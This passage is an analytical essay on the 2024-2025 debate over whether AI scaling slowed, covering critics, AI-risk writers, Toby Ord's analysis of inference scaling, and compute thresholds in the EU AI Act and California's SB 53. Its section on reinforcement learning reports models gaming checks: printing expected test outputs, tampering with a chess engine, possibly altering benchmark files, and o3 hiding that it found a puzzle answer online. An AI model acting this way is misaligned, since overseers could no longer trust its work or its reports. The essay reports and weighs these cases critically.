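Marcus had announced diminishing returns seven months before the news reports did. In April 2024, his *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* plotted the scores of successive OpenAI models on MMLU, a set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored far higher than GPT-2, and GPT-4 far higher than GPT-3, but the newly updated GPT-4 Turbo scored barely higher than GPT-4, which was then 13 months old.

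He acknowledged that scores on this graph could not exceed 100%, and that mistakes in the questions may put the practical ceiling nearer 95%. So he chose a test that left more room for improvement, the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections. He guessed that bright people score 90% or more on it. Again, scores rose sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and modestly from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. He also counted five to seven recent models from various companies at about GPT-4's level, with none decisively ahead.

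The second test addresses the ceiling problem, but neither graph shows that scaling had stopped working. The graphs would have the same flat stretch if a company had not yet finished a much larger model. Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, but the *Wall Street Journal*'s later account of Orion suggests that OpenAI was still working on its next big model at the time.

In February 2025, Marcus discussed his best example of a larger model, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025). Musk said Grok 3 had used 15 times the computation of Grok 2 and would be the smartest AI on Earth. Marcus found that it invented a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, and could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

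Under Kaplan's exponent, 15 times the computation lowers loss by about 13%, so anyone who took the scaling laws literally should have expected Grok 3 to keep making mistakes. Those mistakes do count against the belief that scale would soon produce AI smarter than any person. Musk had predicted such AI for around the end of 2025, and in 2022 the DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas had declared "The Game is Over!" because all that remained was making models bigger. Other items on Marcus's list, such as the payments company Klarna's reversal on AI and the end of Humane's AI Pin, a wearable gadget, are weak evidence about pretraining because both could have happened for ordinary commercial reasons.

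### The commodity argument

Marcus argued that investors valued companies such as OpenAI on the assumption that scaling would produce general AI. If it does not, he predicted, these companies will all use roughly the same recipe to make roughly the same product, and customers will choose on price. Price wars will keep revenue low while chips and training runs stay expensive, and investors will eventually notice. In April 2024 he wrote that OpenAI's $86 billion valuation might come to look like that of WeWork, the office-rental company whose value collapsed. In *CONFIRMED* he added that even Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, might take a hit. By February 2025 he was telling readers to expect "a major correction, possibly soon".

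Most of this argument depends on companies' models becoming alike, and very little of it depends on hallucinations. Even flawless models would sell for little more than they cost to run if five companies offered the same one, and a company can make money from an unreliable model if its customers can catch the errors cheaply. Marcus connects the two arguments by saying that hallucinations limit what anyone will pay, which is plausible for medicine or law but less so for drafting emails.

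Prices did fall, but contrary to the argument, this had not kept OpenAI's revenue low by the time GPT-5 came out. Although Marcus was right that OpenAI was not making a profit, the general collapse he expected had not come by October 2026.

### One scaling law becomes three

Marcus's most direct accusation that believers had changed the subject came in a later post. On 19 November 2024, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the company's Ignite conference that a new scaling law was emerging for test-time compute. Marcus replied that one law had become three. The first related performance to pretraining and, he said, no longer really held. The other two related performance to post-training and to the time a model spends on each problem.

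Marcus had practical complaints about the new scaling laws. Longer reasoning uses more chip time on every question, and by OpenAI's own account of o1, it helps on only some problems. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3 at almost everything, but o1 was sometimes no better than GPT-4. Marcus guessed that the method works best in closed domains such as mathematics, where a developer can generate large amounts of reliable training data.

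His main objection was that the meaning of "scaling" had changed. It used to mean that someone who knew the amount of data and computation could predict fairly exactly how good a model would be. Now, Marcus wrote, it meant only that the model would probably get better by some unknown amount if developers kept increasing something. He called the new claim "vastly weaker", and he cared about the difference because the old claim had justified specific and very expensive bets by letting companies tell investors what a billion dollars would buy. Under the new claim, companies can only try something and see what happens.

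The accusation fits some believers better than others. Kaplan and colleagues predicted loss and left open whether lower loss would carry over to real tasks, so they never made the exact forecast of ability that Marcus describes. Marcus knew this, having made the same point in 2022. But executives did talk as if ability followed a law. Marcus quotes Sam Altman telling the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator that deep learning gets better with scale "predictably", and comparing the discovery to a new square in the periodic table. Someone who heard that and then heard Nadella had good reason to feel that "scaling" now meant something different.

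In Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?*, Nick Potkalitsky, who writes about AI and education, described the same substitution as a matter of belief. He called scaling a "collective faith" and thought the industry was replacing it with a faith that a long series of clever tweaks would deliver the progress that bigger models had not. People handled evidence loosely that month. Potkalitsky credits the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz with the remark that more chips were no longer bringing smarter models, while Marcus credits it to Horowitz's business partner, Marc Andreessen.

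### Insiders and their stories

Three Princeton researchers, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, published a more careful criticism, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, in December 2024. They share Marcus's suspicion of the new story but think it "premature" to declare model scaling (training larger models on more data) dead. They had long warned that it faced obstacles, and they saw very little new information in November that could explain such a sudden change of mood.

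Some critics argue that developers had used up most of the readily available data on models of GPT-4's class, so going further was always going to take new ideas, and nobody outside the companies knew how many had failed. Their example is YouTube. A company could train a model on the videos themselves instead of the transcripts, which might give it new abilities or might do nothing. Google is probably the only company able to find out, and outsiders did not know whether it had tried.

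They accept that companies had done larger training runs and kept the results to themselves. But they don't take this as proof that model scaling had reached its limit, because technical failures could explain it as well as disappointing models could.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest three reasons why so many people in the industry changed their story at once. More than two years after GPT-4 finished training, fewer people believed that its successors were just running a little late. Once one company admitted to problems, it became easier for the others to do so. And o1 let companies save face, because they could admit that larger models had disappointed while announcing a switch to inference scaling.

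The timing only partly supports the critics' case. OpenAI had announced o1 before the November reports, so it did not invent reasoning models as an excuse for them. But according to the *Journal*, its researchers had been struggling with large training runs since 2023, and management may already have known that it would need a new story. OpenAI would have made the same announcement whether it had found a better use for its chips or was covering up a failure, and I don't think the public record shows which was true.

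More broadly, Narayanan and colleagues advise against deferring to insiders' forecasts. The usual reason for deferring is that insiders have seen unreleased models. They think this gives insiders at most a few months' advantage, because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their models, and a few months matter little in a three-year forecast. They also don't think technical expertise helps much, since academics have it too and most AI forecasting is crude extrapolation of trends. They argue that the future of large models depends more on whether scaling makes business sense, which engineers tend to neglect. They weigh insiders' small advantages against the money and influence insiders gain when people believe certain forecasts. They mention self-driving cars, which the industry overestimated for most of a decade.

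Their example is Ilya Sutskever, who had a reason to praise scaling at OpenAI because the company needed to raise money. At Safe Superintelligence he had to persuade investors that a company with far less capital could compete, and he started talking about the limits of data "as if it were some epiphany". The motive is real, but we can't tell from it whether he was wrong, and Narayanan and colleagues think the point about data was already well known. His earlier remarks at OpenAI on the pace of scaling also make his shift less sudden than they imply.

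Extending their advice from forecasts to testimony would also be a mistake. The employees who told reporters that Orion was disappointing were insiders too, but they were describing a model they had used, and what they said was bad for their employer. Narayanan and colleagues see no reason to doubt that the larger runs took place. Critics also have interests. Marcus has promoted hybrid systems for decades and complains that language models have left no "oxygen" for other approaches.

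Their prediction about what would come next has held up better than a verdict of "wall" or "no wall" could have. They expected reasoning models to bring quick gains in the short term, because nobody had yet tried many of the easy improvements, but they expected those gains to be uneven. A model can reason its way through a mathematics problem, but thinking for longer will not teach it idioms it never learned from a language with little written text. OpenAI's o1 had improved a lot on mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, less on biology and hardly at all on English.

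They doubted that inference scaling followed anything like a law. OpenAI's chart of o1's mathematics scores had no labels on its horizontal axis, so outsiders could not use it to extrapolate. *Inference Scaling fLaws*, their paper, found that when a system keeps generating solutions until a checker accepts one, a slightly unreliable checker can make results worse after about ten attempts. They agreed with Marcus that the word "scaling" had lost its precision, but they were much more cheerful than he was and thought research might become more interesting if progress depended on ideas again.

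### Newport's tuned-up car

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, brought the argument to a much wider readership in *The New Yorker* in August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out. In a summary of the essay on his website, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he explains that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were breakthroughs because OpenAI had made the models larger and pretrained them on more text. Sometime after GPT-4, he writes, the same approach began to bring smaller gains, and from around the autumn of 2024 the companies turned to post-training.

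Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his analogy, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and when the next car was not much more powerful, the industry turned to improving the ones it had. Companies could still report progress on benchmarks, but Newport thinks the new gains were narrower and lacked the large practical leaps people had come to expect. He concludes that post-training can produce better products, but not the jumps that executives' boldest predictions require.

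The car comparison accurately describes where the companies moved their effort, but it assumes the point in dispute, that tuning cannot add abilities the factory left out. GPT-5 fixed about twice as many of the software faults on SWE-bench Verified as the much more expensive GPT-4.5 did. Programmers could reasonably call that a large practical improvement, while people who use chatbots for other things might not notice it.

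Newport's evidence that usefulness had stalled is thin. He quotes Marcus, who had not heard many companies say that 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's, and he mentions that more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. But many of GPT-5's unhappy users disliked its personality, which has little to do with ability, and GPT-5 was probably not a much larger model than its predecessors.

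### One belief in two camps

Marcus and the Princeton researchers question whether the evidence supports the forecasts, while critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attribute the forecasts to the TESCREAL ideologies. Gebru and Torres developed this account before the November reports, and it does not depend on how well any model performs. Torres joined the reaction to GPT-5, however, with a round-up of the model's blunders that Marcus recommends.

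Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make a similar case without tying it to the slowdown. Hanna is the research director of the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, and Bender is a linguist who worked with Gebru on the argument that language models are "stochastic parrots" that repeat a lot with little understanding. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no precise meaning and that companies define it to suit themselves. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit.

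According to Hanna and Bender, believers in AGI expect one of two futures. In one, a machine with the right values brings limitless abundance, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects. In the other, superintelligence wipes everyone out, as the AI-risk advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky fears. Hanna and Bender think both versions make a program that predicts words look capable of running public services or doing science by itself, and draw attention and public money away from existing problems towards a hypothetical machine. In an interview for KPFA's *Hyping AI*, they said to expect neither convenience and productivity nor a robot apocalypse.

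If Hanna and Bender are right, the reports about Orion mattered less than either camp thought. In their view, language models were never on the way to general intelligence, and a larger model is not a mind whether it succeeds or disappoints. New results therefore do little to weaken their position, but this also means they can't easily use the slowdown as evidence for it.

A related charge is that belief in scaling is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) state this more clearly in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, which distinguishes two claims that both go by the name "scaling hypothesis". The first is that a model's error falls as a power law as computation grows. They consider this falsifiable because anyone can measure the error and compare it with the curve. The second is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge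 as the error falls, which they consider unfalsifiable because it does not say which abilities will emerge or when.

They wrote this in June 2024, and it describes what happened in November rather well. If OpenAI had published Orion's loss, people could have tested the claim about error, but no result from Orion could have refuted the claim about new abilities, because a believer could always expect them in the next model.

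But the objection only works against people who make the vague claim. Musk gave a date for AI smarter than any person, and the date passed. The $100 billion threshold is an odd definition of intelligence, but it can be checked. Hanna and Bender's account also fits some AI-risk advocates badly. Toby Ord's forecast for AI that could take over the world spans nearly a century, which is hard to describe as faith that such AI is nearly here. A range that wide does make his forecast difficult to refute, since even several disappointing models would hardly change it.

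## How AI-risk advocates read the slowdown

Platformer briefly treated the November 2024 reports as good news for people who fear advanced AI, because a roadblock before superintelligence would give researchers more time to align AI systems with human values and everyone else more time to adapt to existing systems. It then wondered whether this was wishful thinking. Zvi Mowshowitz, Garrison Lovely and Toby Ord all accepted, at least for a while, that bigger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, but they still thought the danger was real. They disagreed about whether the slowdown gave people more time, and Ord thought the new way of improving models brought problems of its own.

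### A wall and rapid progress at once

Mowshowitz writes a weekly newsletter on AI and argues for strong precautions. In mid-November 2024, his best guess was that both sides were partly right, because pure scaling was hitting a wall but AI was still improving quickly as companies found other methods, starting with o1.

He wanted to know how training runs could disappoint while the heads of the same companies promised general AI soon, and he listed four possible answers. The executives might be exaggerating, reporters might have mistaken the ordinary gap between two generations of models for a wall, the models might be improving in ways critics had not noticed, or expectations might have risen so far that rapid progress looked like failure. He didn't choose between them. He put substantial probability on progress getting much harder, but even then he expected AI to improve rapidly for a while.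 He was also sure that people at the leading companies believed their own forecasts, though that doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

People could read the results of FrontierMath, a mathematics test published that week, as a sign of either progress or weakness. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had built it from problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. The leading models solved under 2% of them, after scoring over 90% on older tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the need for such a hard test as a sign of strength, since the models had already beaten the easier ones. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the problems would resist AI for at least several years. Five weeks later OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved about 25%.

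A few people in these circles rejected the premise that pretraining had slowed. One writer on LessWrong argued after the o3 announcement that the companies had not yet built the computers needed for a real test. A decision to build a training system takes one to two years to produce a better model. The writer estimated that the models of late 2024 had used up to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that systems planned for the end of 2025 would allow 5×10<sup>27</sup>, about 250 times as much as GPT-4. The writer thought that ten times the computation might achieve very little, but that several hundred times as much could still bring a qualitative change. On Kaplan's exponent, 250 times the computation lowers loss by about 24%, compared with 19% for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is a larger improvement, but it would be hard to call it a qualitative change on loss alone.

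### Lovely's change of mind

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about the AI industry and its risks, publicly changed his mind. In June 2024 he had predicted that the next generation of models would improve on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessors. He also wrote that if deep learning hit a wall, he would expect investment in AI companies to collapse, sceptics to be triumphant, politicians to be less interested in regulation, and forecasts for the arrival of general AI to move later.

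When Lovely returned to this list in November, he thought something narrower had happened. Pretraining seemed to be levelling off, but o1 offered a way to keep improving models at a much higher price. OpenAI was charging developers six times as much for o1 as for GPT-4o. Lovely concluded that the first AI systems able to do advanced research might cost more than the researchers they could replace. He compared them to cultured meat, which companies can make but not at a price most people will pay.

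A high price could be good news for people worried about AI. Many AI-risk advocates fear a fast takeoff, in which an AI system that can do AI research improves itself so quickly that people lose control of it. If the first such system already needs nearly all the available chips and electricity, it can't run many more copies of itself until someone builds more data centres. Lovely called this a possible "lucky break for humanity", but he also noted that the cost of running a model had fallen almost a thousandfold in under two years. If costs kept falling at anything like that rate, this limit might not last long.

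In January 2025 Lovely wrote that he had been wrong to see only marginal improvement since GPT-4, and that AI was advancing quickly where most people could not see it. Ordinary users still saw chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry", but in about a year the best models had gone from barely beating chance on graduate-level science questions to beating experts. OpenAI said o3 beat experts in their own fields by nearly 20%. Lovely also pointed to research suggesting that more capable models were better at deception and sabotage, and he worried that politicians would ignore progress they could not try for themselves. On the day after OpenAI announced o3, he counted headlines in the *New York Times*, *Wired*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg that suggested AI was slowing down.

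His evidence came mostly from mathematics, science questions and programming, where reasoning training helps most, so it is less informative about other work. He also cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers that MIT later disowned, and he added a note to say so.

Lovely made his most detailed case after the launch of GPT-5, in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. He argued that reviewers had compared GPT-5 with rival products a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older models. *New Scientist* had also reported that GPT-5's gains were smaller than GPT-4's on many benchmarks. When Lovely asked which ones, the reporter named two, MMLU and the coding test HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, the three scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-4's scores left GPT-5 less room to improve on both tests, a problem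 Marcus had acknowledged in his own MMLU graph.

Lovely preferred METR's measure, the length of programming task that a model completes half the time. This was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. The length grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Lovely conceded suggested a relative slowdown. He conceded too much, because the first step took 34 months and the second took 29. The length doubled about every 6.7 months before GPT-4 and about every 6.1 months after it, so progress by this measure had sped up slightly.

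These figures are evidence against the claim that AI as a whole had stalled, but not against the claim that pretraining had, because they include every improvement OpenAI made between the two models. They also concern programming, and Lovely acknowledged other METR work in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers while seeming to help, and in which code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work.

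Lovely thought the mistaken story was already affecting policy. Two days after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lovely connected this with Trump's decision shortly afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The connection is doubtful, since Nvidia had said in July, before GPT-5's release, that the government would let it resume those sales. His broader worry that politicians were losing interest has better support. The *Financial Times* had quoted a think-tank researcher who attributed a change in American policy on AI exports partly to weaker belief in a sudden takeoff.

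In the same article, Lovely criticised OpenAI's policy of releasing its systems in small steps so that society can adjust to each. He argued that the public now dismisses every small step as trivial, and he thought a series of them could become dangerous without anyone noticing. OpenAI had justified publishing a model's weights (the numbers inside it, which let anyone run and modify it) partly by saying that the model added only marginally to what people could already learn about biological weapons. A company could repeat that reasoning with each release until a model gave real help to someone trying to start a pandemic, and it could not take the weights back.

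### If the new computation goes into answering questions

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), Ord argued that many ideas about governing AI assumed growing pretraining runs and would need revision. His argument depends on where companies use the additional inference. Using it to serve customers makes each use of the model more expensive, while companies pay only once for inference used during training, and the results may stay inside the company for some time.

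For the first case, Ord starts with an exchange rate between the two kinds of computation. Two studies, one of them on board games, suggested that using ten times more computation on a task improves performance about as much as using three to ten times more in pretraining. He takes a value inside that range and counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{pretraining} + 0.7 \times \text{inference}$$

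At this rate, a developer needs about 27 times as much inference on every question to match the gain from ten times more pretraining. Under the Chinchilla split, though, ten times the pretraining computation makes a model about three times larger, so it also takes about three times as much computation to run. Getting the gain through inference therefore takes roughly nine times as much computation per question as getting it through pretraining, which is close to the tenfold increase that Ord gave on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

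Ord assumed that each new GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the last, so a model two steps beyond GPT-4 would have needed 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. He reasoned that if a company reached the same ability through inference, work that might have cost a dollar an hour would cost about $10,000 an hour. The company could also run fewer copies of the model. Dario Amodei had estimated that the chips used to train a new model could run millions of copies of it as soon as training ended. If each copy uses a hundred times more computation, the same chips can run only one per cent as many.

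High running costs make the arrival of human-level AI more gradual. If the systems were cheap to run, a company could put millions of artificial workers on the market as soon as it finished training them. If they cost more than people, few businesses would hire them at first, and more would as the price fell. Meanwhile, researchers could study them and governments could see them at work. Ord suggested that even a system costing a million dollars an hour would be worth running for a six-hour demonstration at the United Nations. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, added that an AI system trying to take over would not find enough chips in the world to run the copies it needed. Wiblin guessed that costs might fall by a little less than a factor of ten each year, so a system at $10,000 an hour might cost about $10 three years later. Ord warned that the cost might instead stop falling while still too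 high for most tasks.

He also expected stolen weights to become less valuable. If pretraining stays near GPT-4's level, a thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which was already falling about fourfold a year, and still has to pay for all the inference. By the same reasoning, published weights would be less useful to honest users and less dangerous if misused. On the podcast he was less sure, because an organisation with a great many chips could use inference to make something much stronger from old weights, although it could perhaps have trained its own model anyway.

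Other effects worried Ord. Inference can run in many smaller data centres, whereas a large training run usually needs its chips in one place. Governments would find it harder to track frontier models by watching the biggest sites, and companies would have less need of the large power plants whose approval gives governments some influence over them. Richer users would also get better answers. Ord worried most that the companies and their governments could use a million times the normal amount of inference on a few questions that mattered to them. A rich organisation could afford to use a system for strategy even if the system cost too much to replace millions of workers.

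OpenAI's pricing gives some reason to doubt that the whole market would follow this path. GPT-5, its reasoning flagship, cost developers no more per token than GPT-4o, although a reasoning model writes more tokens per answer. Ord presented the expensive future as one scenario, which assumed that pretraining would stay near GPT-4's level while reasoning training remained comparatively cheap.

### If it goes into training

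A company can also use inference to improve its training data, by adding a reasoning model's checked solutions in mathematics and programming to the text for the next base model. Ord thought this might relieve the shortage of good text. As evidence of the shortage, he cited court documents in which Meta staff described LibGen, a library of pirated books, as essential to matching the best models. If synthetic text works as well as human writing, pretraining can start growing again, and most of the old thinking about AI governance still applies.

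He was alarmed by the possibility of a loop in which each improved model helps train the next. DeepMind had already built one for the board game Go in 2017, with its program AlphaGo Zero. The program began with a network that estimated from a position which moves were promising and who would win. DeepMind strengthened it by adding a search through thousands of continuations before each move, and had this slower, stronger version play 25,000 games against itself. It then trained the network to choose, without searching, the moves that the search had found. The improved network made the next search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the process.

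Within 72 hours the program could win 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games it stopped improving. Its rating was about 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search its rating was 3,055, roughly professional level. Researchers call the general method iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means giving the model more time to think, and distillation means training it to reach the same answer without that time.

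A developer could try this with a language model by letting it reason at length, training a new model to give the final answers directly, and repeating the process with the new model. If it worked, each round could take much less time than a new pretraining run, and the finished model would be cheap to use. That would reverse the two comforting features of Ord's first scenario, the slow arrival of powerful systems and their high prices.

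On 80,000 Hours he put the chance that this exact method would work below half, and perhaps at 10%, but he called the chance that something similar would work substantial. Go has an unambiguous winner, so DeepMind always knew which games to learn from. Mathematics and code often have clear answers too, but a developer can't send a regulator 10,000 versions of a letter to see which is most persuasive. The process might also stop after the first round instead of the thousandth. Ord, who later estimated that RL itself scales poorly, thought the range of plausible dates for transformative AI had widened in both directions as a result.

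Secrecy makes this scenario worse. The public learned how good GPT-4 was by using it, but a company running such a loop might keep its best model for its own researchers. Most of the rules in force when Ord wrote concerned models that companies released to others. Outsiders would not be able to tell whether progress had sped up, and politicians would not respond to systems they had never seen. Ord therefore wanted companies to disclose what their unreleased models could do and any immediate plans for stronger ones.

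### Laws that count training computation

Ord's sharpest criticism was of legal thresholds that use training computation to separate a few potentially dangerous models from thousands of harmless ones. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10<sup>26</sup>. Ord objected that a model trained below the threshold might perform like one above it if given enough inference. In his example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP performs like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> when it uses 10,000 times the normal inference.

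At his exchange rate of 0.7 the equivalent is about 6×10<sup>26</sup>, slightly less than he said. The result also depends heavily on the rate, which his two studies left uncertain. Here is how much more inference a 10<sup>24</sup> model would need to match a model trained at each legal threshold:

| Exchange rate | To match 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | To match 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
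| 0.7 | about 27 times | about 720 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 100 times |

Few models could benefit from such multiples in early 2025, because most methods stopped helping at much lower multiples. But Ord noted that OpenAI had already shown o3 using about 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. He suspected that OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, performed better than a system pretrained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP while remaining technically below that line.

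Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher, made a related argument about timing. He uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the highest ability that developers can reach by scaling pretraining alone with the resources they have. If that limit starts to hold them back, they will look for other methods, and rules built around pretraining will no longer match how companies make models. He worries that the rules would then lose their effect just as risks from the new methods were growing.

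The legal definitions are broader than the phrase "pretraining threshold" suggests, and they treat post-training differently:

| Law | Threshold | How post-training counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Added to the total if it happens before release, as is the computation used to generate synthetic data |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations creates a new covered model |
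| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Fine-tuning, RL and other material changes all added to the total |

The SB 1047 row follows an analysis of the bill prepared for the California Assembly while it was in committee. The bill's fine-tuning clause applied only to models that were already above the bill's threshold before fine-tuning. A developer who applied a lot of RL to a smaller base model would therefore have fallen outside that clause, and been covered only if the RL counted as part of the model's original training.

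SB 53 closes that gap by explicitly listing RL among the computation that counts, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in a database of AI laws. The EU AI Act reaches much the same result in its preamble, which covers work meant to improve a model before release. The EU also counts the computation used to make synthetic training data. Neither law counts the computation that a customer uses after release, so Ord's criticism does not apply equally to his two scenarios.

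A limit on the computation used to run models would also be hard to add. Ord said legislators had been regulating an object, the trained model, and would now have to regulate what people do with it. A single extreme use is also hard to detect. On his rough figures, an ordinary answer takes about 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's training took about 10 trillion. An answer using a million times the usual computation would take a billion tokens, only one ten-thousandth of the training total. He suggested a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of long reasoning, but thought it would make the rules more complicated and the line less clear. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, raised the same question for the EU but left it open. By the time of the podcast, Ord doubted the thresholds could be saved. He still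 thought other controls on chips could be useful, such as requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are.

Defenders reply that nobody should expect thresholds to measure danger precisely. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Ord cites, had argued in 2024 that training computation was the best available first filter. Regulators can estimate it before a model exists, check it afterwards, and use it to decide which models deserve closer tests. California's legislators asked for much the same qualities in SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold that also counted the computation customers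 use when running a model would do badly on all three.

I think this reply is right about most models, because the companies best able to use huge amounts of inference also train very large models, which already exceed the threshold. It is weaker for a small model trained to reason well, which the filter would miss. The AI Act could still cover such a model, because the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California has no equivalent. According to a later analysis for the California Assembly, legislators removed models below the compute threshold from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. They acknowledged in the law's opening findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be necessary.

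Governor Gavin Newsom raised the same weakness before anyone reported a pretraining slowdown. In his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, he also thought the bill overreached and applied strict standards to basic functions. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report led to SB 53. The California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "light-touch" bill built on transparency.

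SB 53 partly addresses Ord's worry about secret models. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But the company does the assessments itself, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. Officials may learn that a company has a much stronger model than it has released, but voters and other governments won't learn this from the summaries.

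### What RL might bring back

Ord also worried about how RL makes a model behave. When he revisited his earlier estimates of existential risk in 2024, he thought AI had developed in a fortunate direction. The game-playing systems of the 2010s learned by pursuing rewards and had no idea what people valued. Language models learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and they did not pursue goals by default. Developers took this approach because it was the easiest way to build general systems, not for safety reasons, and Ord called it a gift.

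He thought the turn to RL was undoing some of that gain. A developer rewards a reasoning model for reaching an answer that passes a check, so the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord and Wiblin gave several examples. Coding models that couldn't solve a problem had written programs that printed the answers the tests expected. A model told to win at chess had tampered with the opposing chess program. One company had announced that it used DeepSeek's R1 to make some of the code that runs on Nvidia chips up to about 100 times faster, but outsiders found that the gains were spurious. Ord believed the model had in some cases altered the files that measured the code's speed.

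Ord himself made a discovery in OpenAI's launch material for o3, which showed the model solving a visual puzzle. In the puzzle, the numbers 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 mark the positions of a gear stick and the missing one is R, for reverse. Ord read the model's reasoning and found that halfway through it had searched the web for the puzzle, reached a newspaper page with the solution, and then written as if the idea about cars had just occurred to it.

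These cases are not equally strong evidence. Searching the web was not obviously cheating, since OpenAI had given the model a search tool and may itself have made a mistake by choosing a puzzle with a published answer. Researchers had set up the chess experiment to see whether a model would cheat. The faked speed measurements are more worrying, because the company believed them and announced them. But none of the examples shows how often RL causes such behaviour, which would require comparing the same base model with and without RL. Ord also mentioned a case that predates reasoning models, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried in 2023 to persuade a journalist to leave his wife.

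Ord's second concern was that RL has a poor record of producing general ability. When DeepMind trained programs to play some 50 Atari games, it had to train a separate one for each game. If reasoning training works the same way, models may become superb at mathematics and programming but improve little elsewhere. That would slow the arrival of general AI, but it wouldn't make coding agents more honest.

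The Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful about reasoning models. Because they write out their steps, researchers might be able to catch deception that they could not have seen in an ordinary model. The think tank said this would work only if the written steps reflect what the model is really doing, and the o3 puzzle shows why that matters. Ord caught the web search by reading the reasoning, but the sentences that followed gave a false impression of where the answer had come from.

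Wiblin thought that more misbehaviour by RL-trained models might at least produce "warning shots", failures serious enough to persuade the public and regulators to act. Ord was unsure, because people might get used to a long series of small deceptions. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some of these failures to the state, whether or not the public notices them. A developer has 15 days to report that a frontier model deceived it to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers would probably not have to report a coding assistant that fakes its test results.

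## How accelerationists, investors and AI companies read the slowdown

The people with the most money at stake responded to the November 2024 reports in conflicting ways. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic said that AI would keep improving, mostly because developers could now add computation outside pretraining. Several investors and opponents of AI regulation accepted that progress was slowing, and some of them used this to argue that AI-risk advocates had been wrong. But if models were still improving quickly by other means, the trouble with pretraining was little evidence that AI was safe. If progress had stalled, investors had reason to worry about the companies they were funding.

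### "There is no wall"

OpenAI declined to comment on the reports about Orion, according to Platformer. Then, on 14 November, the day after Bloomberg's story, Sam Altman posted "there is no wall" on X. TIME reported that he was answering a post in which Gary Marcus said his predictions of diminishing returns had come true.

Altman gave no reasons. O'Toole (2024) suggested some in *AI Quotation of the Year*, noting that companies were building powerful new chips and supercomputers and that algorithms were improving quickly. Platformer thought Altman might be denying only the conclusions people drew from the employees' claims, not the claims themselves. If so, his post was consistent with Orion having disappointed its makers. He may also have been thinking of o3, which OpenAI announced five weeks later.

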